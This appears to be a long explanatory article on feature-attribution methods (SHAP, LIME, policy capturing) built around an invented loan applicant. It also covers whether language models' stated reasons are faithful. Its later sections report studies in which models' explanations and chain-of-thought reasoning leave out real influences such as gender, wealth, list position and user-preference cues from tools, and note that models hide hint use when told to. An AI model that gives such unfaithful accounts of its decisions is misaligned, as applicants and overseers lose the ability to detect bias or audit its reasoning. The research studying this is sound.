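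Boosted trees and logistic regression predicted the same income class for 200 people in census data, but their top three factors nearly always differed by at least one. The top factors were typically marital status, relationship and occupation for the boosted trees, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore investigate the logistic regression model and pass the boosted trees.

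The size of the effect is uncertain. The study used different SHAP estimators for trees and for logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap. With LIME on five of the data sets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Retraining can also matter a great deal for models other than boosted trees, since pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55. Thackshanaramana argues that retraining can't explain the difference because boosted-tree models trained with different random seeds gave identical rankings, but that result suggests that the seeds hardly affected training.

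Each of these explanations could be true to its own model, just as −60 and −30 are each correct for one version of the lender's formula. The lender can say which factors lowered her score in the model it uses, but it shouldn't present them as the reasons she is a bad risk, because different factors might lower her score in another model that predicts equally well.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of factors can be faithful, stable and complete when the factors are strongly correlated. The researchers checked the proof by computer. Suppose a payslip and a bank statement carry the same information about regular pay. One accurate model may rely more on the payslip and another on the bank statement. A faithful ranking has to put the payslip first for one model and the bank statement first for the other, so it changes when the lender retrains. A ranking that stays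 the same must be wrong about one of the models or leave the two inputs unranked. The lender can avoid the problem by reporting "evidence of regular pay" as a single factor, so it doesn't have to rank the two documents.

### When a contribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that using a factor's contribution to predict the effect of a small change in that factor can be no more reliable than guessing. People often make such predictions. For example, if income contributes −40, they may conclude that a little more income would help.

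Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete is another name for the efficiency condition that Shapley values meet. Linear means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each factor gets the contribution it would get from its own effect alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The proof works like this:

1. Take one applicant and a narrow range around one of their inputs, such as incomes from 38 to 42.
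2. Choose two opposite behaviours within that range. In one model the score rises with income, and in the other it falls.
3. Outside the range, bend each model until the applicant's contribution, measured from the baseline, has the same value in both.
4. Anyone who sees only the contribution can't tell which model produced it.

Two invented models that use only income show how this happens.

| Income | 38 | 40 | 42 | 50 |
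|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 52 | 60 | 68 | 100 |
| Score in model B | 68 | 60 | 52 | 100 |

With 50 as the baseline, an income of 40 contributes −40 points in both models, but a pay rise of €2,000 raises the applicant's score by 8 points in model A (a rising model) and lowers it by 8 in model B (a falling model). If a rule uses only the contribution and labels every falling model correctly at least 80% of the time, it must also label some rising models as falling about 80% of the time or more. Someone who ignored the contribution and said "falling" 80% of the time would do just as well.

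The theorem assumes a type of model flexible enough to bend in this way, such as a neural network, and a baseline that includes cases outside the narrow range. It also concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the methods do better on ordinary trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and used the methods to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

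These tests concerned the effects of changing an input by up to 10% of its range, which a contribution doesn't measure. In the two-model example, −40 is the correct difference between the applicant's score and the score at an income of 50, but users draw further conclusions from it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the measured survival benefit, though such values don't establish this.

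They propose stating the question exactly and running the model many times to answer it. For ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This guarantee assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. The lender's rule version has no such limit, because its score jumps at a debt share of 20. One run is enough to answer a single question, such as what Anna would score with €2,000 more income.

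### Credit for a factor that changes nothing

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on other grounds in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They start from abductive explanations, the minimal sets of factors that guarantee a result. A factor is relevant if it appears in at least one of these sets and irrelevant otherwise. They expect an irrelevant factor to get a weight of zero, but they prove that it can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

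An invented scoring rule shows how far this can go. It uses two facts about an applicant.

| | Regular pay | No regular pay |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 10 | 10 |
| No guarantor | 20 | −20 |

Suppose an applicant with a guarantor and regular pay scores 10. Having a guarantor is enough to ensure that score, so regular pay is irrelevant. If the four combinations of these two factors are equally common, the average score is 5, and the factors' Shapley values must add up to the other 5 points.

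- **Guarantor first:** learning about the guarantor raises the expected score from 5 to 10, and learning about the pay adds nothing.
- **Pay first:** learning about the pay raises the expected score from 5 to 15, and learning about the guarantor lowers it to 10.

Averaged over both orders, the guarantor contributes (5 − 5) / 2 = 0 and regular pay contributes (0 + 10) / 2 = 5. All the weight therefore goes to regular pay, which made no difference to the score, and none to the guarantor, which determined it.

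Critics questioned how general such examples were. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) replied in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that there are arbitrarily many of them among models with yes/no inputs and outputs. They also found the problem in models that predict numbers, including models with a limit on how steeply the output can change. So the fault is not confined to a few odd formulas, but constructed examples don't show how often it occurs in the models that lenders or hospitals use.

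Shapley values can also be defended as measuring how much learning a fact about an applicant changes the expected score. If someone does not know whether an applicant has a guarantor, learning that the applicant has regular pay raises the expected score by 10 points. That is useful for describing applicants in general, but telling an applicant who already has a guarantor that the score depended on their pay would mislead them.

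The critics no longer reject the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws entirely to the value function, which defines what a set of known factors is worth. SHAP uses the model's expected output as this value, while one alternative gives a set the value 1 if it guarantees the result and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the guarantor would then get a weight of 1 and regular pay a weight of 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires more generally that a factor get a weight of zero if and only if it is irrelevant. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) describes a simple change to the SHAP software that fixes some of the faults.

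The alternative value function in the example loses information that many users want. A weight of 1 doesn't show how many points the guarantor was worth or whether the effect was good or bad. Like abductive explanations, the function is hard to calculate for a large model. It is more useful to a person who asks what settled a decision than to one who asks how a score came about.

### What the recipient already knows about the model

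How much Anna can learn from her weights depends on what else she knows. Suppose the lender uses the plain version and tells her the baseline, her score and her three contributions. If she also knows that the model is a weighted sum, she can work out the whole formula. For example, an income €10,000 below the baseline lowered her score by 40 points, so each extra €1,000 adds 4 points. If she doesn't know what form the model takes, she can't use the same numbers to say for certain what would happen at other incomes.

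Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it lets the recipient rule out some predictions about other cases that could not be ruled out from the type of model and the result alone. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can isolate any finite number of other applicants in tiny regions of their own and give them any scores, without changing the SHAP values of the applicant whose result is being explained.

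SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited. A tree with at most three yes-or-no tests on any path can give only eight different outputs, so its outputs for everyone else cannot be arbitrary. Slopes become informative if there is a limit on how fast they can change. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest providing such facts about the model with the explanation. This is a practical reply to the impossibility results, but an explanation counts as informative if it rules out even a few possibilities, and it may still leave out most of what the applicant wants to know.

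The recipient may also have reason to distrust whoever supplies the explanation, because a party under scrutiny can make its explanations look harmless even when the model is not. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied whether outsiders could detect made-up explanations by collecting many decisions with their explanations and checking them for consistency. For complex models with many inputs, this could take an enormous number of queries. An auditor who can run the model directly is in a much better position, because they can calculate the weights independently and test them on altered cases.

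### What to state alongside the weights

A list of weights is much easier to trust if it comes with the method, the baseline, the uncertainty and a measurement of fidelity. The checklist from Sarpong and Commey, filled in earlier for Anna, covers the method, the baseline, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability.

If the method uses random samples, the weights are uncertain, so the lender should repeat the calculation and report how much each weight varies. Anna's values are exact, so they have no sampling error. The lender should also say whether other models that predict equally well give similar reasons. To measure this, Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between the models' explanations. In the 24 data sets, another model's explanation had an 89% chance of agreeing when this average was above 0.7, and a 34% chance when it was below 0.5. For Anna,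 the rank correlation between the plain and rule versions is −0.87. If both versions fit past loans equally well, the lender should warn her that the order of the factors depends heavily on which version it chose.

A fidelity figure means little unless the report states the test, the altered cases and how the errors were averaged. On the six altered cases in the earlier table, Anna's Shapley values predict the change in her score with an average error of 20 points. The lender can reduce that error to zero by reporting the SHAP interaction values described earlier, which separate the joint effect of debt and the missed payment from their individual effects.

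## Factors and weights when a language model decides

So far, the invented lender has used a formula with three numerical inputs. Suppose the lender now gives Anna's application letter to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to answer written requests in writing. Anna writes that she earns €40,000, spends 22% of it on debts, and missed one payment last spring while changing jobs. The model refuses the loan. When the lender asks why, its reply cites the missed payment.

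A lender can ask the model how much weight it gave each factor in a refusal. This is quick and needs no baseline or distance measure, but the answer is more text from the same system and may not describe what produced the refusal. The lender can compare these stated weights with fitted weights, which an analyst estimates from the model's decisions.

### Finding the factors in a text

Anything in Anna's letter can affect a language model's decision, including her first name, a spelling mistake or the order of the facts. Before anyone can weigh the factors, they have to decide what the factors are and how to measure them.

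The list of factors can be long. *JudgeProfile* (2026) uses 87 attributes of the text to explain language models' verdicts on which of two answers is better. How the factors are measured also matters. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people said how much they valued certain qualities in AI answers, then rated some answers. Their stated priorities bore almost no relation to their ratings when the researchers measured the qualities with proxies taken from the text, but the relation was positive when they used other participants' impressions of the answers. A gap between stated and fitted weights can therefore come partly from measuring the factors poorly.

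Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the cases themselves, so that they know the value of every attribute, though such cases are tidier than real letters.

### Recovering weights from decisions

Psychologists developed a way to do this for human decision-makers, called policy capturing. Brunswik Society (2022), a page from an association of judgment researchers, traces the name to informal discussions at a US Air Force personnel laboratory. The Air Force wanted to put a value on assigning each person to each possible job, according to *Creating Mathematical Models of Judgment Processes*. The method has four steps:

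1. Write many cases in which the factors vary, if possible independently of one another.
2. Ask the decision-maker to score each case or make a decision about it.
3. Find the regression equation that best predicts those judgments.
4. Read the weights from its coefficients.

Suppose the language model behaves exactly like the lender's rule version, but nobody knows this. An analyst writes eight letters, one for each combination of Anna's facts and the reference applicant's, and has the model score them. The weighted sum that best fits the scores has weights of −40 points for income, −40 for debt and −30 for the missed payment, the same as LIME gave with its widest neighbourhood.

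This weighted sum accounts for 82% of the variance in the eight scores. The other 18% comes entirely from an interaction the sum leaves out, the rule that a missed payment counts only when debt is above 20. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe the unexplained share as a measure of a judge's inconsistency, but that does not apply here because the rule version always gives the same letter the same score.

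*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used this approach to find the weights that Google's Gemini 2.0 gave to candidates' characteristics when it scored how well they matched a job. The researchers varied the characteristics at random, so each coefficient shows the average effect of changing one of them. The regression accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores, and the paper concludes that the model behaves as if it applied a weighted sum. This describes the average case reasonably well, but as the lender's example shows, a regression can account for most of the variance and still miss an interaction that decides some people's cases.

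Factors in real applications are usually correlated, so measures of importance can again disagree. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw coefficient because it doesn't depend on how strongly the factors are correlated. But as with the lender's formula, raw coefficients can't rank factors measured in different units.

Fitted weights describe behaviour and may not match the steps a person or machine takes to reach a decision. Doherty and colleagues say hundreds of studies have still found models with such weights useful, for example in showing people how they weigh information.

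### How well people know their own weights

Fitted weights can also be used to check what people say about their own decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. In one experiment, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

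In another experiment, women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her and then said how each fact had influenced their ratings. Their accounts correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence and −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her.

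Other people, who had seen only a short description of each fact, guessed the effects about as accurately as the participants had reported them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people judge what would plausibly have influenced them rather than observing what did, and are right when the plausible factor is the real one. They proposed that a self-report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Critics later reanalysed the experiment with different statistics and found clear evidence that the participants had some access to their reasons.

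Newer experiments also suggest that people have some access to the weights behind their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes, each home described by nine attributes, and then state how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films it was 0.57. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

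About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which makes a high correlation easy. When these people are excluded, the average correlations are still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of another person's choices and were paid for accuracy described that person's weights less accurately than the person did, which meets Nisbett and Wilson's test.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that anyone would accept as reasons for choosing a home, and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for influences that people would miss, although they found the effect of position by accident while trying to test whether the smell of the clothes mattered. People may therefore be good at weighing the reasons they recognise and still overlook other influences.

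### Asking a language model for its weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a similar test on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Each character's options had five attributes, such as a flat's ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight from −100 to +100 for each attribute. They then trained the models on 5,000 examples of the characters' choices, without showing them the weights.

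After this training, the models' choices closely followed the weights. The researchers fitted weights to these choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. In a second round of training, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

| Correlation between stated and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
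|---|---|---|
| Original model, which had not learned the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning from the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in stating weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row serves the same purpose as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders. The weights were random, so they could not be guessed from common sense, and the original models' guesses were nearly worthless. The trained models must therefore have learned something about the weights that guided their choices. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also have taught it to describe that way of choosing, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models inspect their own calculations.

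The second round of training also helped with characters the models had never seen, for whom they chose using weights they already had. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging for a lender, which doesn't know the true weights and so can't train a model on them directly. But a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half the variation in the fitted weights unexplained. All the tests also involved choices between options with a few listed attributes.

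In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested newer models that had no special training. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. Across four families of models, the regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the models named the attribute with the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time.

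The mismatch was partly due to cases where the two largest contributions were close. In the quarter of cases where they were closest, the named attribute differed from the fitted one 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. When the researchers replaced one of a drug's attributes with an irrelevant one, the symmetry of its packaging, the models called it the most important less than 1% of the time.

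### Influences that the model leaves out

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares 35,223 reasons that language models gave for choosing hotels with the fitted importance of each attribute. The two rankings broadly agreed, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 depending on the model. As with the stockings, however, position in the list influenced choices but was almost never given as a reason. It accounted for 4.1% of the total importance and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons.

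Conversely, one model mentioned brand in up to 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2.0% of the importance. The models rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which accounted for 9.4%. A hotel owner who relied on those reasons would probably spend too much on the brand and too little on getting more reviews.

A language model may choose differently when the same facts come in a different order. Freedman and Toni presented each problem in four ways, varying the order of the attributes and which option came first, and ran each version three times. Two runs of the same problem produced the same choice 73% of the time and the same named attribute 62% of the time. Some of this variation is random, since a model can give different answers to an identical request. An explanation of one answer may therefore not apply to the next, even if the applicant's circumstances haven't changed.

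A personal characteristic can also change the result. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older model, to choose between a man of 54 and a woman of 26 for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender.

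This paired test requires someone to suspect gender in the first place. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for such factors in hiring, university admissions and lending, using 2,500 artificial applications for the loan task. The search looks for concepts that shift the decisions and discards those mentioned in the model's reasoning. A concept counts as a hidden bias only if it passes a strict statistical test, because a search through many concepts would otherwise find some by chance.

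### Comparing reasons with effects

Matton and colleagues turned the comparison in the nursing example into a general measure. For each question:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the text, such as the candidates' ages.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept removed or replaced, and leaves the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers the original and each altered version 50 times.
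4. The researchers measure how much each change shifts the answers, and how often the explanations cite that concept as an influence.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between those two figures across the concepts.

To measure the shift, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

shift = Σ p(answer after change) × ln [ p(answer after change) / p(answer before) ]

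The KL divergence is 0 if the change has no effect. For the nursing candidates, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. Gender therefore has a clear effect, but its mention rate is zero, which lowers the faithfulness score.

The researchers tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Bias questions | Medical questions |
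|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The samples are small and the margins of error wide, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. GPT-4o's score on the bias questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answer (0.03), and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect (0.64).

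Part of that effect came from caution. When the question mentioned the men's wealth, GPT-4o almost always answered that nobody could tell, and gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. When the researchers removed the wealth, the model often chose the man who was asking for help. The question was at least as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity can't have been the only reason for the caution. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers, also contributed.

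A medical question described a young woman who had collapsed and was refusing treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had little effect on the answer (0.07), but never mentioned that she was alert and oriented on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32). A doctor who checked only the stated reasons would have missed the fact that most influenced the answer.

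### Whether written reasoning mentions the cue

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that this reasoning can leave out an influence on the answer, even though it might seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. When they used questions designed to bias the model, its written explanations left out its reliance on the bias. The usual test since then has been to add a hint to a question and, if the answer changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

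In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models …*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue revealed which side the user preferred. The cue was either a plain summary or raw emails, notes or browsing history, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool such as email search.

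The researchers counted how often the answer took the user's side and how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. From these they calculated how often the answer followed the cue without saying so:

hidden share = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those include reasoning that mentions its influence, the hidden share is 20% of all answers. In all 15 models, the hidden share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. Models also stated the decision in their reasoning less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. This matters for lending because a model that looks up an applicant's bank records would receive many of the facts through a tool and in raw form.

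Telling the models to name the source of each relevant fact did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. The narrowing in the three Qwen 3.5 models was not a real improvement, because it came mainly from a rise in the hidden share for cues in the user's message.

The hidden shares are uncertain for two reasons. First, an answer can take the user's side by coincidence, even though the researchers excluded cases where the model had already taken a firm position without the cue. Second, another language model judged whether the reasoning stated the decision, and a different judge found more such statements for every model tested, although it confirmed the main differences.

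Other recent results are more favourable. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tended to write out their use of a coded hint even when they could have decoded it silently, unless they were told to hide it. The difference may arise partly because decoding a hint is a step in solving the problem, while agreeing with a user needs no separate step.

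*Lie to Me* (2026) finds that models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. If the lender sends Anna only the final answer, she may never learn of an influence that appears in the reasoning. How often the models acknowledged a hint also varied by model family and type of hint. They acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

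### Reading factors from internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers the model calculates between reading a letter and writing a reply. A pattern in these numbers may correspond to a concept, such as the applicant's gender, even if the reply never mentions it. Finding such a pattern shows that the information is present. To learn whether the decision depends on it, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the decision changes.

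A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a tendency. The audit that produced the earlier sensitivity indices for university admissions used this technique. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used steering vectors to make three small models acknowledge hints more often, but the models still followed the hints about as often as before. This suggests that using a hint and mentioning it are partly separate, so it may be possible to improve a model's explanations without changing its decisions.

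*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026) aims to detect unfaithful reasoning by putting the model's computation into words. These methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which a lender usually doesn't have if it rents the model over the internet. Nguyen and Cox's method improves what a model discloses but doesn't produce a list of factors with weights.

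### Can a self-report serve as an explanation?

The case for self-reports is that they contain real information. Stated weights often agree with fitted ones, training can improve them, and models rarely name an absurd factor. Self-reports are also in plain language and take almost no work to obtain, whereas fitted weights require many invented cases.

Fitted weights are also an imperfect standard for judging a model's self-reports, because they describe average behaviour, while a self-report is about one case. In the eight-letter example, the missed payment has the smallest fitted weight, −30 points compared with −40 for income. But the deletion test showed that in Anna's case the missed payment is worth 60 points and income only 40. A self-report that the missed payment mattered more than her income would therefore be correct, but a comparison with the fitted weights would count it as an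 error.

Freedman and Toni partly answered this objection by testing individual cases. In 314 cases where the model named one attribute and the regression pointed to another, they removed each attribute in turn. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the model's changed it 36% of the time. The regression was usually the better guide, but the model's own answer was sometimes right.

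More seriously, the self-reports in these studies left out influences such as gender, wealth and position in a list, which few people would accept as good reasons for a decision. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know about these influences. A self-report that mentions only income and debt is therefore weak evidence that nothing else affected the decision.

A self-report is therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than as an explanation. If the missed payment is the reason given for refusing Anna, the lender can remove that sentence from her letter and run both versions many times. With 50 runs of each, the difference between the two approval rates could be off by up to about 20 percentage points, so a small difference would prove little. If the approval rate rose from 10% to 80%, the lender could tell Anna that the missed payment made a large difference. The lender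 should also test changes to her name, her gender and the order of the facts, even though none of these appeared in the self-report.

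## What people learn from being shown the weights

Suppose the lender works out Anna's contributions correctly and states the method and the baseline. Anna, or the loan officer who handles her case, still has to read them. Researchers have tested several things that an explanation might help people do:

- predict the system's output for a new applicant
- predict what a change, such as €2,000 more income, would do to the output
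- notice when the system makes a serious mistake
- make better decisions with the system's help
- judge whether a decision is fair

An explanation can help people with one task and be useless or even harmful for another, so a claim that they "understood" it means little unless the study reports what they could do afterwards.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two factors (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. All versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

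In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing what price the model would give. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than those with the eight-factor black box, even though people would have come closer to the real prices by copying the model.

Participants also had to price a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was much too high. People who could see that coefficient, which explains the mistake, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results. In both experiments, people who saw the most information, eight factors with all their coefficients, made the worst estimates.

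The researchers suspected two causes. Reading the coefficients may have drawn attention away from the apartment, and guessing the model's price first may have fixed a high number in participants' minds. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients then did no harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when they got no warning, but the difference was not significant among those who did.

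A lender could copy both ideas by having loan officers write down their own view first and by flagging unusual applications. Flagging would be harder than in the experiment, where the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual.

### Rules, weights and shortcuts

Weights are not the only readable format. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people on a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms by six attributes. Some participants saw weights to multiply and add up, some saw a decision tree, and some saw a mixture of the two. They predicted the network's output in 40 cases, then tried to reverse it in 40 more by changing one attribute. These are the clearest differences in accuracy:

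| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for wine, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Predict the output for mushrooms, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Reverse the output for wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Weights worked better for wine, where the attributes have fairly simple, additive effects, while rules worked better for mushrooms, where the effects are less linear, although the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. People found rules harder to remember. Their accuracy on mushrooms was only 63.9% when the tree was hidden, whereas hiding the weights made no significant difference. By this logic, the lender should list the weights for the plain version and state the rule for the rule version. "A missed payment counts only if your debt share is above 20%" is easier to apply than a list of three contributions.

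In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud while they worked. Some multiplied and added roughly, skipping attributes that seemed too small to matter. Others ignored the numbers and judged by whether an attribute with a large positive or negative effect looked high or low. To reverse an output, some repeated the change they had made in an earlier case, though it might not suit the new one.

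Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these shortcuts into a simulated user called CoXAM. Its memory of a number fades unless it has used the number often or recently, and it learns to favour the strategy with the highest value:

value = chance of success − γ × time needed

Here γ is how much the person minds spending time. Across twelve test conditions, CoXAM's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for predicting outputs and 0.72 for reversing them. According to the simulation, people who saw rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of their attempts to reverse an output. This strategy was quick but the least successful.

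The two sets of experiments had different results on whether showing more weights overloads people. In the apartment study, eight visible coefficients were much harder to use than two. In the wine and mushroom study, showing six weights instead of three made no significant difference. One possible reason is that the second study admitted only people who passed a comprehension test, which another 300 failed. A lender can't screen applicants this way, so the apartment results are probably the safer guide for a letter to the public.

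### Contributions mistaken for advice

Compared with Dora's, Anna's debt contributes +40 points. If Anna took the plus sign as advice, she would conclude that more debt would help her, but each extra percentage point would lower her score by 5 points.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an applicant for a higher credit card limit. Each person looked at three explanations in turn and answered the same questions about each. They mostly read correctly what an explanation showed, but when it lacked the answer to a question, they seldom noticed and inferred one from a guess about how the explanation worked.

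| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | People who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions (SHAP) | The sign and size show what changing the factor would do | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The factors to change are the ones that mattered most | 7 of 9 |
| ICE curve | The steepest or most striking curve belongs to the most important factor | 9 of 9 |

Showing people all three explanations on one screen did not reliably help, although together the explanations contained every answer. People tended to settle on the one they liked and either ignored the others or used them to confirm their interpretation. This is a problem for the otherwise sensible advice to give applicants both contributions and counterfactuals.

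Telling people what an explanation can't show worked better. In an online test with 316 people, one group saw only the explanation and a short note on its purpose. A second group could also ask a chatbot questions, and it told them when the explanation could not answer one. For a third group, the chatbot also provided a different explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions without the chatbot.

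| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot states limits and adds a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| ICE curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", so the groups with a chatbot may have scored higher partly because they learned to choose that option more often. That can't fully explain their higher scores, because they also did better on the questions that could be answered from the contributions (about 80%, compared with 68%). They also spent about six minutes longer on the study than the first group.

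### Experts read the charts badly too

Experienced people misread contributions too, since the causal claims that Sarpong and Commey criticise come from published papers. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company examine a model of people's incomes. Each used either SHAP charts or the curves of an explainable boosting machine. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so that being 38 seemed to predict a high income.

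Only four of the eleven participants noticed the problem with age. One who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they didn't really know what SHAP values were but trusted them because the software was popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw explanations with the factor names rearranged so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants did, but no less confidence in the explanation, and they were about as willing to put the model into use. Participants read the boosting machine's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. This result supports using models with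 readable curves, although the two kinds of chart described different models.

A later experiment suggests that charts can even make experts less careful. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 practitioners questions about a similar data set and model. Those with ready-made charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Those without charts had to find or write their own analysis code, which accounts for some of the extra time but may also have made them think. The researchers attribute the result to satisficing, or stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. Interactive tools took more effort and did not solve the problem, although the researchers had expected them to encourage more thought.

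### Whether a decision seems fair

Applicants may care less about predicting a model than about whether it treated them fairly. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, presented invented refusals, for example of loans or cheap car insurance, with four styles of explanation:

- a list of factors and their influence
- the change in each factor that would have reversed the decision
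- a similar past customer who had turned out badly
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or income

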